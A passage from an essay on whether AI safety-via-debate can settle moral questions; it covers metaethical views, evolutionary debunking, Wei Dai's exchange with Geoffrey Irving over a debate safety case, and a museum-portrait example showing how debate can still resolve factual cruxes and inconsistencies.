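If moral facts are independent of us, a debate could in principle track them as it tracks physical facts, but only if people's intuitions respond to them. Evolutionary debunking arguments give a reason to doubt that they do. People feel that they owe more to relatives than to strangers, and natural selection would have favoured this feeling because it helped relatives survive, whether or not it was correct. If that fully explains the feeling, people would be equally likely to have it if it were false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A debate that narrowed a moral question to such feelings would produce a verdict with the same ratio, however carefully it was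 run. A defender of moral facts can reply that evolution also gave people the ability to reason, which they have since used to discover things that never helped their ancestors survive.

If moral truth is what we would conclude on ideal reflection, intuitions are more useful, because reflection starts from them. A good debate might be part of that reflection. But someone has to define ideal reflection, and different ways of reflecting may lead to different conclusions. If 70% of reasonable ways lead to returning the portrait and 30% to keeping it, there is no single right answer in this sense, though many debates with different judges and orders of argument might roughly reveal the split. If moral truth depends on each person's own reflection, a verdict is also weaker evidence for people whose values differ from the judge's.

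If there are no moral facts, the likelihood ratio of a moral verdict is undefined, because a moral claim can't be true or false. The verdict is then just the judge's decision. A judge who can't decide may be torn between incompatible ways of thinking rather than uncertain about a hidden answer, and more evidence may not resolve that. Debate could still correct the judge's factual mistakes and show which of their attitudes conflict.

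Metaethics has no known correct answers to check against either, so a debate about which metaethical view is right would face the same difficulties. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how debunking arguments affect the main technical approaches to aligning AI systems with human values. They favour a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, imagined delegates for rival moral theories negotiate over what to do. This avoids having to decide which theory is true, though someone must still decide how many seats each theory gets.

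### Wei Dai's exchange with the safety case's authors

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that philosophy resembles an endless debate. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of debate could settle every philosophical one. People can keep changing their minds as new arguments appear, without ever knowing that they have reached the right answer. A commenter suggested building better and better models of human philosophical reasoning and comparing them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

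Dai raised these concerns in response to the safety case UK AISI published in 2025. A judge facing an unfamiliar kind of question may give a confused answer or need a lot of time, and philosophy is very slow. Dai also worried that it is path-dependent, because people who have accepted a wrong idea are hard to talk out of it. He thought the split between the analytic and continental traditions, which approach philosophy very differently, might be an example. People may still make progress if left alone, he wrote, but the process seems too fragile to withstand much outside pressure.

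Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, broadly agreed with the concerns but was more optimistic. He suggested that people could understand parts of philosophy well enough to turn them into formal theories. Dai answered that formal theories had often looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. Irving compared such theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong but still works for many purposes. Even if debate can't give people a better theory that the AI systems have found, it may show them when a question falls outside the range where their own theory is reliable.

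Astronomers knew in 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, more than 50 years before Einstein explained why. In the same way, a debate might establish that adding up people's well-being works fairly well for comparing hospital budgets but is unreliable for comparing populations of different sizes. The comparison with physics is weakest where a theory's limits are in dispute. Mercury's position showed that Newton's theory had failed, whatever anyone thought of it. Tännsjö thinks we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so he would not count it as a failure of adding up well-being.

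Irving acknowledged that this approach would limit what people could do with AI systems, because the systems might have a better theory that people could not use. He thought this could be acceptable unless people needed the better theory to keep up with competitors, but he was not confident in the whole picture. Dai replied that the theory of rational choice is in a far more confusing state than the comparison suggests. In a separate comment, Irving wrote that systematic bias in people could make the answers unsafe even if debaters explored every branch of an argument.

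Another participant thought that Dai had combined two kinds of question. Some have a right answer that takes a lot of work to find, and these can make debate difficult in technical subjects too. Others, including ethical ones, have no right answer, so people have to weigh their intuitions and work out what they want. The participant agreed that choosing a bad way to deliberate could waste most of the future's value, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

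That reply defends debate as a method for technical research, but it accepts that debate can't settle moral questions by itself. It also takes a side on whether independent moral facts exist, because someone who believes they do would put ethics among the questions whose answers take a lot of work to find. Technical and moral questions are also hard to separate in practice. Researchers deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release must judge both how much risk there is and how much is acceptable.

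Deliberation would also need protection from skilled persuaders. *Wei Dai's Shortform* argues that defending against AI persuasion may require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good, which could take several decades. Meanwhile, people will have to make moral decisions, and many will ask AI systems for advice.

### What debate can still do

Many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, and debate can help with those. Suppose the museum's director would return the portrait if the family had sold it under threat and would keep it otherwise. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they did. The evidence is in an archive that the debaters have read and she has not, much as the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment had read stories that the judges had not. Verdicts in that experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 7. An equally strong verdict that the family was threatened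 would raise her estimate to 75%, and with it her confidence that she should return the portrait. This helps her whichever metaethical view is correct, because the debaters were not trying to settle her values.

Debaters can also expose inconsistency. If the director says claims lapse after two generations, Alice can point out that last year the museum returned a drum that soldiers had taken from a village in 1890. The director must then find a relevant difference between the two cases, change her rule, or conclude that the museum should have kept the drum. The contradiction doesn't determine which she should choose, but she can confirm it herself.

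A rival adviser may also mention people the director has forgotten. If Alice speaks only of the grandchildren, Bob has a reason to bring up cousins who owned a share of the portrait and received nothing from the sale. The director can then consider them even if she gives Bob's conclusion no weight. But each debater gains only by raising points that help its side. The family and the museum might both prefer to share ownership, but neither Alice nor Bob would gain by proposing that in a debate over whether to return the portrait or keep it.
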